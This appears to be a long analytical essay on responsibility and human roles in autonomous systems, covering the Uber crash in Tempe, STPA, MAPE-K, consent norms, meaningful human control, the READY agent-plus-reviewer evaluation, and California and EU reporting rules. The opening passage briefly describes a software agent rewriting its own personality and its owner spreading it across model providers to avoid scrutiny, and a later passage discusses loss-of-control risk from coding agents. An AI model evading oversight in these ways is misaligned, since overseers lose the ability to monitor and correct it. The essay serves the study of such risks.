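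OpenClaw's developers share some responsibility for a default file that lets software agents rewrite their own personality. The companies that supplied the language models had less opportunity to notice a problem, because the owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company would see everything the agent did.

Shambaugh also faced a practical difficulty that Matthias doesn't discuss, because somebody was responsible but Shambaugh couldn't find out who. He therefore wants rules that make software agents traceable to their owners, make the owners liable and require platforms to enforce this.

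### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves only part of it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes accidents in which people blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the machine. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and of the organisations behind it.

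One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, then stalled the aircraft. They made serious errors, but other people had decided how much they practised and what the cockpit displayed when the autopilot disconnected. An operator who made serious errors can therefore still be a moral crumple zone, if they get more of the blame than their control over events would justify.

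### The crash in Tempe

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe on the evening of 18 March 2018. The software's errors and the missing emergency braking were only part of what went wrong. The car also had a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over when necessary.

Macrae, who analysed 48 reports and other documents about the crash, writes that Vasquez looked away from the road for nearly 11 of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

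Police calculated that Herzberg needed to walk another 2.1 feet to get clear, which takes about half a second at an ordinary walking pace. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. If the car had gone just 8 percent slower from then on, it would have arrived half a second later, so an attentive driver could probably have saved her life.

Uber's managers had made it less likely that a driver would be attentive. Five months before the crash, they cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Shifts lasted around eight hours, and drivers had to take a break only after four and a half hours of continuous driving. Bainbridge thought a motivated person could watch for a rare event for only half an hour. The cars had driven this circuit about 50,000 times, so a driver had little reason to expect trouble. The company had no automated system to check whether drivers were paying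 attention.

The engineers, meanwhile, relied on the driver. Their software did not account for where a pedestrian outside a crossing might be heading, although safety drivers met such pedestrians regularly. Whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it lost the record of her movements it needed to predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second in case the detection was wrong, without alerting Vasquez. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

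Each group relied on a safeguard that another had weakened. Nobody at Uber was responsible for noticing this, because the company had no dedicated safety manager for its tests and no formal safety plan. Vasquez and her colleagues couldn't halt testing if they saw a problem.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to prevent the complacency that automation encourages. Other contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, after California revoked its permission to test.

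The criminal case was much narrower. In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment.

| Who | What they did | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Looked away from the road | Conviction and three years of supervised probation |
| Uber's engineers | Left emergencies to the driver and delayed the alarm | No charges |
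| Uber's managers | Halved the crew and didn't check drivers' attention | No charges; the company reached a settlement with Herzberg's family |
| Arizona's officials | Supervised the tests lightly | Criticism from federal investigators |

Vasquez only partly fits Elish's description. She had working brakes and a clear duty, so it is hard to argue that she deserved no blame. But she didn't control the crew's size or the delay before the alarm, and prosecutors charged nobody who did. They may have had a sound legal reason, since it is easier to prove that one person watched a phone than that a series of management decisions was criminal. Criminal convictions are therefore a poor way to identify everyone who contributed to a death.

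### Blaming nobody and blaming the last person

An account based on the responsibility gap would focus on the software. Nobody at Uber chose to have it classify Herzberg as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, so it might seem that nobody should answer for her death. An account that stops at the moral crumple zone would focus on Vasquez, who was supposed to be watching. Both leave out the engineers who configured the car and the managers who put it on the road with one driver.

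The two errors need different corrections. Someone who finds nobody responsible has probably looked only at what the software did while running, and should ask what kinds of failure people could have foreseen before the run. Someone who blames only Vasquez has found one responsible person, but should also ask who set her working conditions and whether anyone would notice if she stopped watching.

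A company can't consistently use both accounts in its defence. If it puts a safety driver in a car because the software might fail, it has foreseen that the software might fail. It then has a duty to make sure the driver can realistically catch the failure.

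## Which methods put people into the model of the system?

A company that relies on a safety driver could check before a vehicle's first trip whether the driver has a realistic chance of catching a failure. Its engineers would need a model that includes the driver and the managers who set the driver's shifts. Engineers, computer scientists and philosophers have developed several methods that include people, which differ in whom they include and in how easily an outsider can check the result.

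### Safety as a control problem

In a traditional hazard analysis, engineers divide a machine into parts, estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. Leveson and Thomas (2018) object in the *STPA Handbook* that these estimates assume random failures, and that software and people don't fail at random. An accident can also happen when no part has failed. When a Tupolev airliner landed in Moscow in 2012, the touchdown was soft and there was a crosswind, so the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate. As a result, the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This accelerated the aircraft, which eventually hit a highway embankment.

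Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is their alternative. It has four steps:

1. Analysts list losses and hazards. A loss is an outcome that somebody with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. For a nuclear plant, releasing radioactive material is a hazard, while the wind that carries it to a city is part of the environment, because engineers can't control it.
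2. They draw a control structure, which shows who or what can give instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back. Every controller acts on beliefs about the situation. If the controller is a person, these beliefs are called a mental model.
3. For each instruction, they look for conditions in which it would create a hazard to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
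4. They look for the causes of these unsafe actions, and for reasons why a safe instruction might have no effect.

Analysts apply the same steps to people as to software. For example, pilots can switch off an aircraft's brake computer. It is unsafe for them to leave it on when the brakes behave abnormally, or to switch it off when the brakes work normally and the aircraft needs the computer to prevent a skid. An arrow in the drawing shows that somebody can give an instruction, but analysts don't assume that anyone will give it or obey it.

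Engineers still use STPA for new kinds of machine. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies it to a robot that assists with mammograms.

### A robotaxi and its remote assistant

*Systems-Theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) applies STPA to remote driving, in which a remote operator steers, brakes and accelerates. The losses it considers are injury and damage, and the hazards are getting too close to an object, leaving the lane, breaking a traffic law, and exceeding a safe speed or force. The same losses and hazards apply to remote assistance, but the unsafe actions are different because a remote assistant gives the car facts and suggestions.

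Suppose a robotaxi stops near a bus and asks a human assistant whether the bus is a school bus with its lights flashing. The loss is an injured child, and the hazard is that the car passes the bus when the law requires it to wait. The control structure has at least three levels. Managers decide how many assistants are on duty and how quickly they should answer, assistants answer the car's questions, and the software drives. The car sends pictures and questions to the assistants, and managers get reports on the assistants' speed and mistakes.

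Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, turns each unsafe action into a requirement, such as "the controller shall provide the command when D" or "shall not provide it when E". For the robotaxi, this could give the following results:

| Unsafe action | Example | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Advice not given | Nobody answers, and the software drives on using its own uncertain guess | Without an answer, the car must keep waiting or move to a safe place |
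| Wrong advice given | The assistant answers "no" while the bus's red lights are flashing | A second assistant must confirm any "no" before the car passes a possible school bus |
| Advice too late | The assistant correctly answers "no", but the bus driver turns on the lights before the answer arrives | The car must discard answers older than a set limit |
| Advice withdrawn too soon | The assistant tells the car to wait, then cancels this while a child is still crossing | The car must check the lights and the road again before it moves |
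| Advice left standing too long | The assistant approves a path around a parked bus, and the approval still applies when children start getting off | An approval must expire when the scene changes |

The second row resembles what happened in Austin. The last two rows apply only to instructions that stay in effect, such as "wait" or "use this path", because a "no" has no duration.

The requirements are only a first draft. For example, instead of setting the time limit in the third row, the engineers would do better to have the car compare the current scene with the picture it sent. If a signal takes 250 milliseconds each way and the assistant needs five seconds to look and reply, the answer arrives 5.5 seconds after the car took the picture. A child walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 7.7 metres in that time, roughly two traffic lanes. A limit short enough to avoid this problem would exclude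 almost every answer.

The first requirement also depends on the context, because waiting is a bad choice on a railway crossing. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection to a remotely operated vehicle. They propose that the conditions in which such a vehicle may drive should depend on its ability to carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a safe stop, using a dedicated system.

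In the fourth step, analysts would ask why an assistant might wrongly answer "no". A better camera would help if the picture was unclear, and training might help if the assistant misread it, but only managers can remove the pressure to answer quickly. The analysis therefore leads from the person who made the mistake to the people who set the working conditions. At Uber, the same analysis could have led from the safety driver to the managers who cut the crew from two people to one.

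STPA doesn't show how likely any of this is. Analysts look for the worst case, so a mistake that happens every week can appear beside one that happens once in a century. The people at risk also have a limited place in the model. Leveson and Thomas recommend drawing the system's boundary around what its designers can partly control, which would usually leave the children and the bus driver outside it, in the environment. Analysts have to choose whose losses count. Hoffmann and Diermeyer mention that passengers may care about punctuality and that operators may have their own interests, but they analyse only injury and damage. In such an analysis, an operator's exhaustion matters only if it could cause injury or damage.

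### A control loop with a human partner

Engineers often use a loop called MAPE-K to organise machines that adapt to their surroundings. The machine monitors itself and its environment, analyses whether anything needs to change, plans the change and executes it, using knowledge (the K) that all four stages share. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, write that the main goal of such a loop is to remove people from it. They cite a literature review that found hardly any human factors in the models these machines use while running.

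The extension adds a human partner at every stage without making the machine less autonomous. The example is the researchers' own system of emergency-response drones, which people follow on screens and can take over with a handheld radio controller.

| Stage | What the machine does in the original loop | What the extension adds |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects data such as position and camera images | It also records people's instructions, workload and response times |
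| Analyse | Checks whether it needs to adapt | People examine live views of what it is doing and why |
| Plan | Chooses its next actions | People can change its goals or plans, and it can plan fewer or different alerts if they respond slowly |
| Execute | Carries out the plan | People carry out part of the work, and the machine asks for help when its confidence is low |
| Knowledge | Stores models of its own structure, behaviour and goals | It also stores what people need to know and what they have told it |

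The views have to be live because people need time to think, and a still picture can be out of date within seconds. The answer about the school bus came late for the same reason.

Once people can also plan, their plans may conflict with the machine's. Cleland-Huang and colleagues call this a tug-of-war and illustrate it with the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. A flight-control program wrongly registered that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle and pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to pull it up. Nobody had designed the system to detect this conflict. A model of the program alone could represent the false reading and the resulting command, but not the pilots' struggle against it.

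The extension works best for supervisors and others who deal with the machine during a run. It has no stage for managers who decide how many drones one person must watch, or for the people the drones fly over. Cleland-Huang and colleagues demonstrate the framework on a system they built, so it still needs testing on other systems. An employer that records an operator's response times to adjust the alerts could also use them to pressure the operator, and the engineers would have to prevent that separately.

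### Who owes what to whom

A control loop can show that an assistant answers a car's questions, but not what the company owes the children on the bus. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) models a sociotechnical system as a small society of people, organisations and the software agents that help them. Norms define what these members must, may and must not do.

One kind of norm is a commitment. Researchers in this field write it as C(debtor, creditor, condition, outcome), which means that the debtor owes the creditor the outcome if the condition comes true. Two commitments could describe part of the school bus example:

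- C(robotaxi company, school district, a car meets a school bus with flashing red lights, the car waits until the lights are off)
- C(assistant, robotaxi company, a car sends a question with a clear picture, the assistant answers correctly within 30 seconds)

If a car drives past the flashing lights, the company has broken the first commitment, and the school district can hold it accountable without finding out whether the software or an assistant made the mistake. If the picture was blurred, the condition of the second commitment was never met, so the assistant has not broken it. Writing the commitments down separately makes it harder for the company to shift all of its responsibility to the assistant.

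Singh wants designers to represent consent as well. In his example, a software agent shares a photograph of its user, Alice, and her friends. A designer could start by prohibiting the publication of anyone's picture without their valid consent. To add accountability, the designer could represent a commitment from Alice to her friend that she will remove the picture within a day if the friend withdraws consent.

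Singh lists nine criteria for consenting "validly". People must communicate their consent, mean it, pay attention, be mentally fit, act without coercion, and have true and complete beliefs about what they are agreeing to. They must also meet legal conditions such as a minimum age, and the other party must not dominate or mislead them. Consent given through many "accept" buttons would fail these criteria, as would the consent of the Muse tester who shared information in the belief that only software would handle it.

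The criteria are harder to apply on a street. Singh writes that, ideally, everyone whom an action might harm should consent to it, but a robotaxi can't ask every pedestrian. A company might reply that people consent by walking there. Singh discusses the same argument in John Locke's political philosophy, where people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent meaningless, since people who refuse it end up under the same laws as everyone else. Similarly, a pedestrian who objects to robotaxis still has to cross the road, so a city would have to justify the rules for robotaxis to them in some other way.

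Setting a norm also doesn't give anyone the means to keep it. The second commitment requires an answer within 30 seconds but doesn't ensure that enough assistants are on duty. Singh's paper is conceptual and leaves open how to verify that a system obtains consent where it should and respects a refusal.

### Meaningful human control

Some philosophers start from responsibility and work back to the control a person would need. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that select their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. A year later it was a central theme of United Nations discussions.

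In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the phrase a theory. They drew on an older account of moral responsibility, in which people are responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and that is their own. For machines, they turned this into two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
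- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

Neither condition requires anyone to operate the machine from moment to moment. A robotaxi could meet both while its assistants are busy with other cars. Someone ready to press a button could fail to provide meaningful control if they don't understand what it does.

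Tracking is hard to check because it concerns what the system would do if the reasons were different. A robotaxi should stop for a school bus because children may be crossing. If its software recognises only yellow buses, it will usually stop when it should, but it would drive past a white minibus letting children out. Testers can vary the colour, the weather and the position of the stop arm, but they can't try every combination. They also need to know whose reasons count when a passenger is late and the law requires the car to wait.

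Tracing requires somebody to judge how much understanding is enough. An examiner could ask a remote assistant whether answering "no" may cause the car to move. A correct answer wouldn't show that the assistant will remember this after several hours of routine questions.

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition, and describe it as more of a philosophy than a specific theory that people can act on. They recommend leaving low-risk tasks to AI, requiring human supervision for moderate risks and having people make the final decision when the risk is high. This is easy to write into a policy, but a manager could claim to comply by appointing someone who approves everything without reading it. Liu and Xu try to exclude such cases by requiring that people's choices really affect the outcome.

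A better diagram of a system may help trace who could learn of a problem and act on it. *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* (Steen, Timan and colleagues, 2024) presents a thought experiment in which two soldiers send five robots into damaged buildings. The usual diagram has two feedback loops, one between each robot and its own sensors and one between the robots and the soldiers. Steen and colleagues add loops to the commanders, to lessons from earlier missions, to the software's developers and to the legal system. They warn, though, that feedback is useful only if it reaches the right people in time and in a form they can use.

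### Testing people and software agents together

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure for how well people and a machine work together, which none of the methods described so far does. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. The paper, written mostly by people at the AI company Scale AI, evaluates a software agent together with an oversight policy, a rule for when a person steps in.

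In their example, software agents audit patients' records. One task is to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The software agent gives a verdict and states how confident it is. If its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The reliability of the combination is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are correct, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up correct. The review rate is 1 − c. The cost per case is the cost of running the software agent plus the review rate times the cost of a review.

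An organisation first sets a target for R, and Chatrath and colleagues then use half of the 750 cases to find the cheapest threshold that meets the target with a margin. They fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The combination qualifies only if the lower end of a 95 percent confidence bound is at or above the target. They also calculate the break-even value, the lowest h at which the combination would still qualify.

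They tested 16 systems. These are the results for three of them at a target of 76 percent:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% | 10.9% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% | 76.2% |
| Lower confidence bound | 79.7% | 82.6% | 72.5% |
| Break-even success rate of reviewers | 80.5% | 67.7% | None |
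| Qualifies | Yes | Yes | No |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 are almost equally accurate alone, but GPT-5.4 would send clinicians 96 more cases per thousand because its stated confidence is a worse guide to whether it is right. The formula implies that about 84 percent of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78 percent of GPT-5.4's. GLM-5.2 was the most accurate of the three without help, but it failed. Reviewers would see so few of its cases that even perfect reviewers would add only about 1.1 points to its lower bound.

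No clinician reviewed any of these cases for the study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that h is 90 percent, and they state that their results depend on this. The assumption is probably generous, since the cases that reach a reviewer may be harder than average, and people who supervised software agents in other experiments often missed errors. Based on the break-even values, if clinicians resolved 75 percent of the cases correctly, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not.

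A hospital might well want a target higher than 76 percent. To reach 85 percent, clinicians would have to review more than 90 percent of cases for every system tested. No combination in the study could exceed 90 percent, because reviewers are assumed to succeed 90 percent of the time.

READY represents the reviewer only as a success rate and a cost. It can't explain why a reviewer makes mistakes, and it counts harmless and dangerous errors equally unless the organisation adds a separate limit on risk. But an outsider can check its claims more easily than a claim of meaningful control, and a hospital could replace the assumed 90 percent success rate with one measured among its own staff.

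### Which roles each method captures

| People | STPA | Extended MAPE-K | Norms | Meaningful human control | READY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers, and people who decide to deploy | As controllers, if analysts include them | Not represented during a run | As parties who owe something | As people to whom tracing may lead | They set the target |
| Configurers | As controllers | As partners who change goals and plans | As parties who owe something | As people to whom tracing may lead | They choose the oversight policy |
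| Supervisors and remote assistants | As controllers with mental models | As partners at every stage | As debtors and creditors | Included if they understand the system | As a success rate and a cost |
| Maintainers | As controllers, if analysts include them | Mostly absent | As parties who owe something | As people to whom tracing may lead | Absent |
| Affected persons | As people who may suffer a loss | Mostly absent | As creditors, and as people who may refuse consent | Through reasons the system should respond to | Only through the definition of success |

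A company could combine some of these methods. For example, it could use STPA to discover that a wrong "no" is dangerous, a commitment to settle who is responsible for it, and a test like READY's to find out whether assistants are accurate enough. None of the methods gives the people affected much influence unless someone invites them to help choose the losses, the commitments or the target.

### Do these methods find hazards that others miss?

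Leveson and Thomas report that, in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found and many more. In some comparisons, analysts studied a system without knowing that it had already had an accident, and only STPA revealed the cause. These results are hard to judge because Leveson and Thomas developed and teach the method, and their handbook cites workshop presentations without giving figures. A longer list of scenarios is also not necessarily better, because some of them may never happen.

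*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compares STPA with fault tree analysis, in which engineers trace an accident back to failures that could have caused it. It describes the two as similar, except that STPA also covers accidents in which the parts interact badly though none of them fails. That difference is a good reason to expect additional findings from STPA.

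*Hazard Analysis of Action Loops for Automated Vehicle Remote Operation* used STPA to examine the connections between remote drivers, dispatchers and a vehicle's software. It found mismatches between people's mental models and the real situation, as well as poorly synchronised and misaligned control. An analysis of the vehicle alone could not have found these problems, since each involves a person.

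Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied STPA and two related methods to an imagined AI company whose staff work with a coding agent. They found organisational gaps that tests of the model would not reveal. For example, the published safety frameworks they drew on named someone who could expand a deployment but nobody who could restrict one. Because they worked from public documents, they can't tell whether real companies have filled such gaps internally. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards.

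There is therefore good evidence that analysts who include people find hazards involving people. It is less certain whether they prevent more accidents. The wrong answer about a school bus in the robotaxi example above is not evidence of foresight, because the case in Austin had already happened. Researchers could run a fairer test by giving several teams the same design before anyone deploys it, having half of them analyse only the machine, and later comparing the teams' lists of hazards with what went wrong. They would need records of what people did in each incident, because without them real hazards involving people might look imaginary.

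## Which records would show what people do once a system is running?

Analysts can compare predicted hazards with what went wrong only if somebody recorded what people did. A machine's logs contain some of that information. The rest has to come from watching people at work, from interviews, or from reports that companies are legally required to make.

### Watching people at work

In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, David Mindell (2015), an engineer and historian at MIT, recalls looking for a job in 1988 at the Deep Submergence Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts. The text comes from his book *Our Robots, Ourselves*, which draws on first-hand experience and extensive interviews, according to MIT. He chose extreme settings for the book: the deep ocean, the high atmosphere and space.

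One of Mindell's cases is the Predator, a military drone that a crew operates remotely. He describes such operators as deeply involved in the events they see and influence. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Predator crews found the work immersive and harrowing, while geologists at mission control felt that the Mars rovers were extensions of their own bodies. A flight log could record every turn and every weapon fired but omit the crew's distress, which might affect their next decision.

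In *Our Robots, Ourselves*, Hathaway reports that Mindell asks of any autonomous machine where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing, and when. Mindell also rejects a "myth of linear progress", in which people first work on the spot, then from a distance, and finally not at all. Tesla's robotaxis fit his view, since software normally drives them but a remote worker can take over at low speed.

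Mindell's findings about close involvement may not apply to Waymo. A Mars rover, one of the settings he studied, has a whole team of experts, while Waymo has about 43 cars for each remote assistant on duty. An observer in Waymo's control room might mostly see assistants waiting or giving short answers.

Observation and interviews are good for finding reasons, workarounds and help that nobody logs, such as a stranger moving a bicycle out of a delivery robot's way. But an observer sees few events, and people may work more carefully while someone is watching. In interviews, people forget things or make events sound neater than they were. Logs cover every trip at all hours with exact times, so they are much better for counting and for studying rare events.

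Researchers can combine logs with observation. Suppose a fleet's logs show 1,000 stops longer than two minutes in a month. An observer follows robots on randomly chosen trips and sees passers-by end 20 of 50 such stops. That is 40 percent, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so passers-by probably ended between 260 and 540 stops that month. Researchers need the observer to detect this help, which the logs don't record, and the logs to estimate how common it was across the fleet.

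### What to ask after an accident

Macrae used the Uber crash in Tempe to develop a framework for investigating failures of autonomous systems. The framework, SOTEC, is named after the initials of its five categories of sociotechnical risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. Within these categories, Macrae defines 24 patterns, each with an example from Uber. Some examples come from press reports that relied on company insiders, so they are less certain than the federal findings.

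| Category | Where the risk comes from | Example from Uber | What an investigator would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | How parts of the system depend on each other | New software could go onto public roads without passing a defined set of track tests | If this part fails, what else fails, and who could stop it in time? |
| Organisational | Roles, supervision and management | The people in charge of operations also had general responsibility for safety | Who was responsible for safety, and did they have the expertise and time? |
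| Technological | What the machine can and can't do | Test cars reportedly disengaged every one to three miles in the weeks before the crash | Was the machine ready for this road, and which protections had engineers switched off? |
| Epistemic | What people know or fail to learn | Staff reportedly took days to review near misses, including a car that drove on the pavement | Who already knew about the problem, and who never heard? |
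| Cultural | Shared values, habits and assumptions | Managers reportedly concentrated on the number of miles driven autonomously | What did managers reward, and could workers object without fear? |

The categories are most useful in combination. The decision to put one person in each car instead of two belongs under organisation, but according to press reports, the desire for more autonomous miles contributed to it. An investigator who asks only about staffing would miss that motive. Uber later acknowledged that the mileage figure could create "perverse incentives".

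An investigator can't use SOTEC to determine which cause mattered most, and almost any company would have some of its 24 patterns. Macrae calls it provisional because it rests on one crash. *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* (Macrae, 2024) later applied it to AI in healthcare and added patterns of resilience that may counter the risks. This addition is important because an investigator who studies only accidents misses the cases where someone, such as a nurse, caught the error.

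Macrae had plenty of evidence because the crash was fatal and federal investigators published what they found. A near miss usually leaves much less evidence, unless a law requires the company to report it.

### What California counts

California used to require companies that tested self-driving cars to report disengagements, which happen when someone or something switches off the autonomous mode. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report every disengagement, including routine and precautionary ones. Ordinary remote assistance didn't count because the autonomous mode stays on, so a car could receive remote help fifty times in a day without a disengagement.

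California abolished these reports in rules approved on 28 April 2026. The California DMV had concluded that it could learn little about safety from disengagements, since test drivers often take over for routine reasons. Its *Order to Adopt* replaces the disengagement reports with two kinds of monthly report for companies with testing permits. The monthly reports became compulsory 120 days after the rules took effect.

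| | Disengagement report (abolished) | System-failure report | Immobilisation report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of testing | With or without a driver in the car | With a driver in the car | Without a driver in the car |
| What it counts | Any deactivation of autonomous mode | Takeovers by the driver in response to a malfunction | Driverless cars that get stuck |
| Remote assistance | Left out while the software kept driving | Left out | Included if an assistant tried to move the car |

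In an immobilisation report, a company must state how long the car stood still before someone drove it, whether a remote assistant tried to help, and how the car left. The options for how it left include a command from a remote assistant, a first responder driving it and a tow truck. The company must also report whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks.

These reports therefore include remote assistance mainly when it comes too late to keep a car from getting stuck. They probably wouldn't include a wrong answer like the one in Austin. If a car passed a school bus that way in California, a police officer who saw it could now send the company a notice of noncompliance. The notice gives the time, place and alleged violation but has no question about whether anyone had advised the car. The DMV would have to request that information separately.

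A company that applies to test without a driver must also describe when its cars request help, how it trains its assistants, how fast they respond, and the average and maximum signal delay. If Tesla or Aurora applied, the DMV would receive the delay figures that both companies left out of their answers to Senator Markey. The description does not have to include how often assistants step in.

The DMV had also planned to require a permit for every remote assistant. It dropped the plan after companies objected that assistants don't drive and that permits would be a burden because these workers change jobs often. Companies must still keep records of their assistants' driving licences. The new rules don't change robotaxi services' separate duties to the California Public Utilities Commission (Covington, 2026).

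### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act contains duties about people for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. These are the main ones in the text adopted in 2024:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers, who develop the system | Design it so that people can oversee it effectively during use. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. |
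| 26 | Deployers, who use it professionally | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Monitor the system, keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, and inform workers before using it at their workplace. |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, assess the effects on fundamental rights. Describe who is likely to be affected, the possible harms, the human oversight, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Notify the authorities of the result. |

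None of this applies yet. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed them until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope.

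Once the duties apply, they should make it easier to find out who was supposed to supervise a system and whether that person had the authority to stop it, but they do less to show what happened. Article 14 requires that a supervisor be able to override the system, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the supervisor must catch. An Article 27 assessment names the groups a bank or public office expects to affect, which may not be the people it harms. The three articles also won't apply directly to robotaxis, because the EU regulates road vehicles through separate approval laws.

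### What came of the call for federal rules

On 31 March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance and said he was working on a bill. The bill would set standards for where assistants work, their qualifications and the signal delay, and would include "robust reporting requirements", according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). It is unclear whether NHTSA opened an investigation in response or the bill got any further.

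In the following months, federal attention went mostly to how the cars behave around other people. In July, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to prevent their vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances, according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. The administration was also working on safety requirements for driving behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A bill by Representative Kevin Mullin would set national standards to keep the cars from impeding emergency work, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

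NHTSA later asked for comments on its national framework for automated vehicles, and NACTO, an association of city transport officials, responded with *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). Rules about emergencies could still reveal some information about remote assistants, since an assistant may be the person who has to get a car out of a fire engine's way.

### Could reporting do harm?

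Companies can lower their intervention counts without making anything safer. They could reclassify some help as customer support, or set the software to guess in situations where it used to request help. Uber's mileage figure suggests how far a company may go to improve a number that the public watches. A regulator can make this harder by writing its own definition of a request for help and by collecting several figures together. If a company's cars stopped requesting help but began to break more traffic laws, the count of violations would reveal the problem.

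Counting requests for help can also make a cautious system look bad. Suppose two fleets each meet 1,000 doubtful situations. The first sends 200 requests for help and makes 2 serious mistakes, while the second sends 50 and makes 10. If fewer requests meant a better rank, the second fleet would come first despite making five times as many serious mistakes.

The California DMV accepted a version of this objection. It wanted data that reflect failures and not "conservative safety practices". It also limited reports of hard braking to roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour, partly because harmless braking could mislead the public about safety. But the narrower reports depend on someone at the company deciding whether a test driver took over because of a malfunction or as a precaution, since only malfunctions are reported. The DMV does require companies to report a failure even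 if a simulation predicts that nothing would have happened. Publishing requests next to mistakes would answer the objection better than dropping the requests, because readers could then see that the first fleet's caution was preventing mistakes.

Workers also have reasons to worry, since an employer could use a log of response times to rush them. But most safety questions don't require names. An investigator can learn a lot from the number of requests per shift, the length of shifts and the share of wrong answers. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others in US aviation since 1976, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. Some monitoring of individuals is still justified where a moment's inattention can kill. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but reviewed the footage only occasionally, and regular checks might have saved Elaine Herzberg.

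Companies also fear giving information to competitors. The DMV replies that exemptions in California's public records law protect trade secrets, and that outside experts who review a company's safety case must keep it confidential. This works for technical details, but it leaves the public dependent on the regulator's judgement. It would be fairer to require every company to publish simple figures, such as requests per thousand miles, on the same day, since no company would give away more than its rivals. Secrecy also causes problems inside a company. A few days before the Tempe crash, an experienced manager at Uber recommended sharing details of safety incidents more widely among its own staff.

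### What a useful record would contain

A deployment record could answer Mindell's questions for one system over a set period, such as a month. It would need five fields, and no single organisation is well placed to fill in all of them.

| Field | Contents | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Who configured the system | Each version of its goals, instructions, permissions and limits, with the date and the person or program that changed it | The organisation that uses it; for a private owner's software agent, the program that runs it |
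| Who can step in | Roles on duty, how many systems each person covers, what they can see and change, and how long they have | The employer, with spot checks by a regulator |
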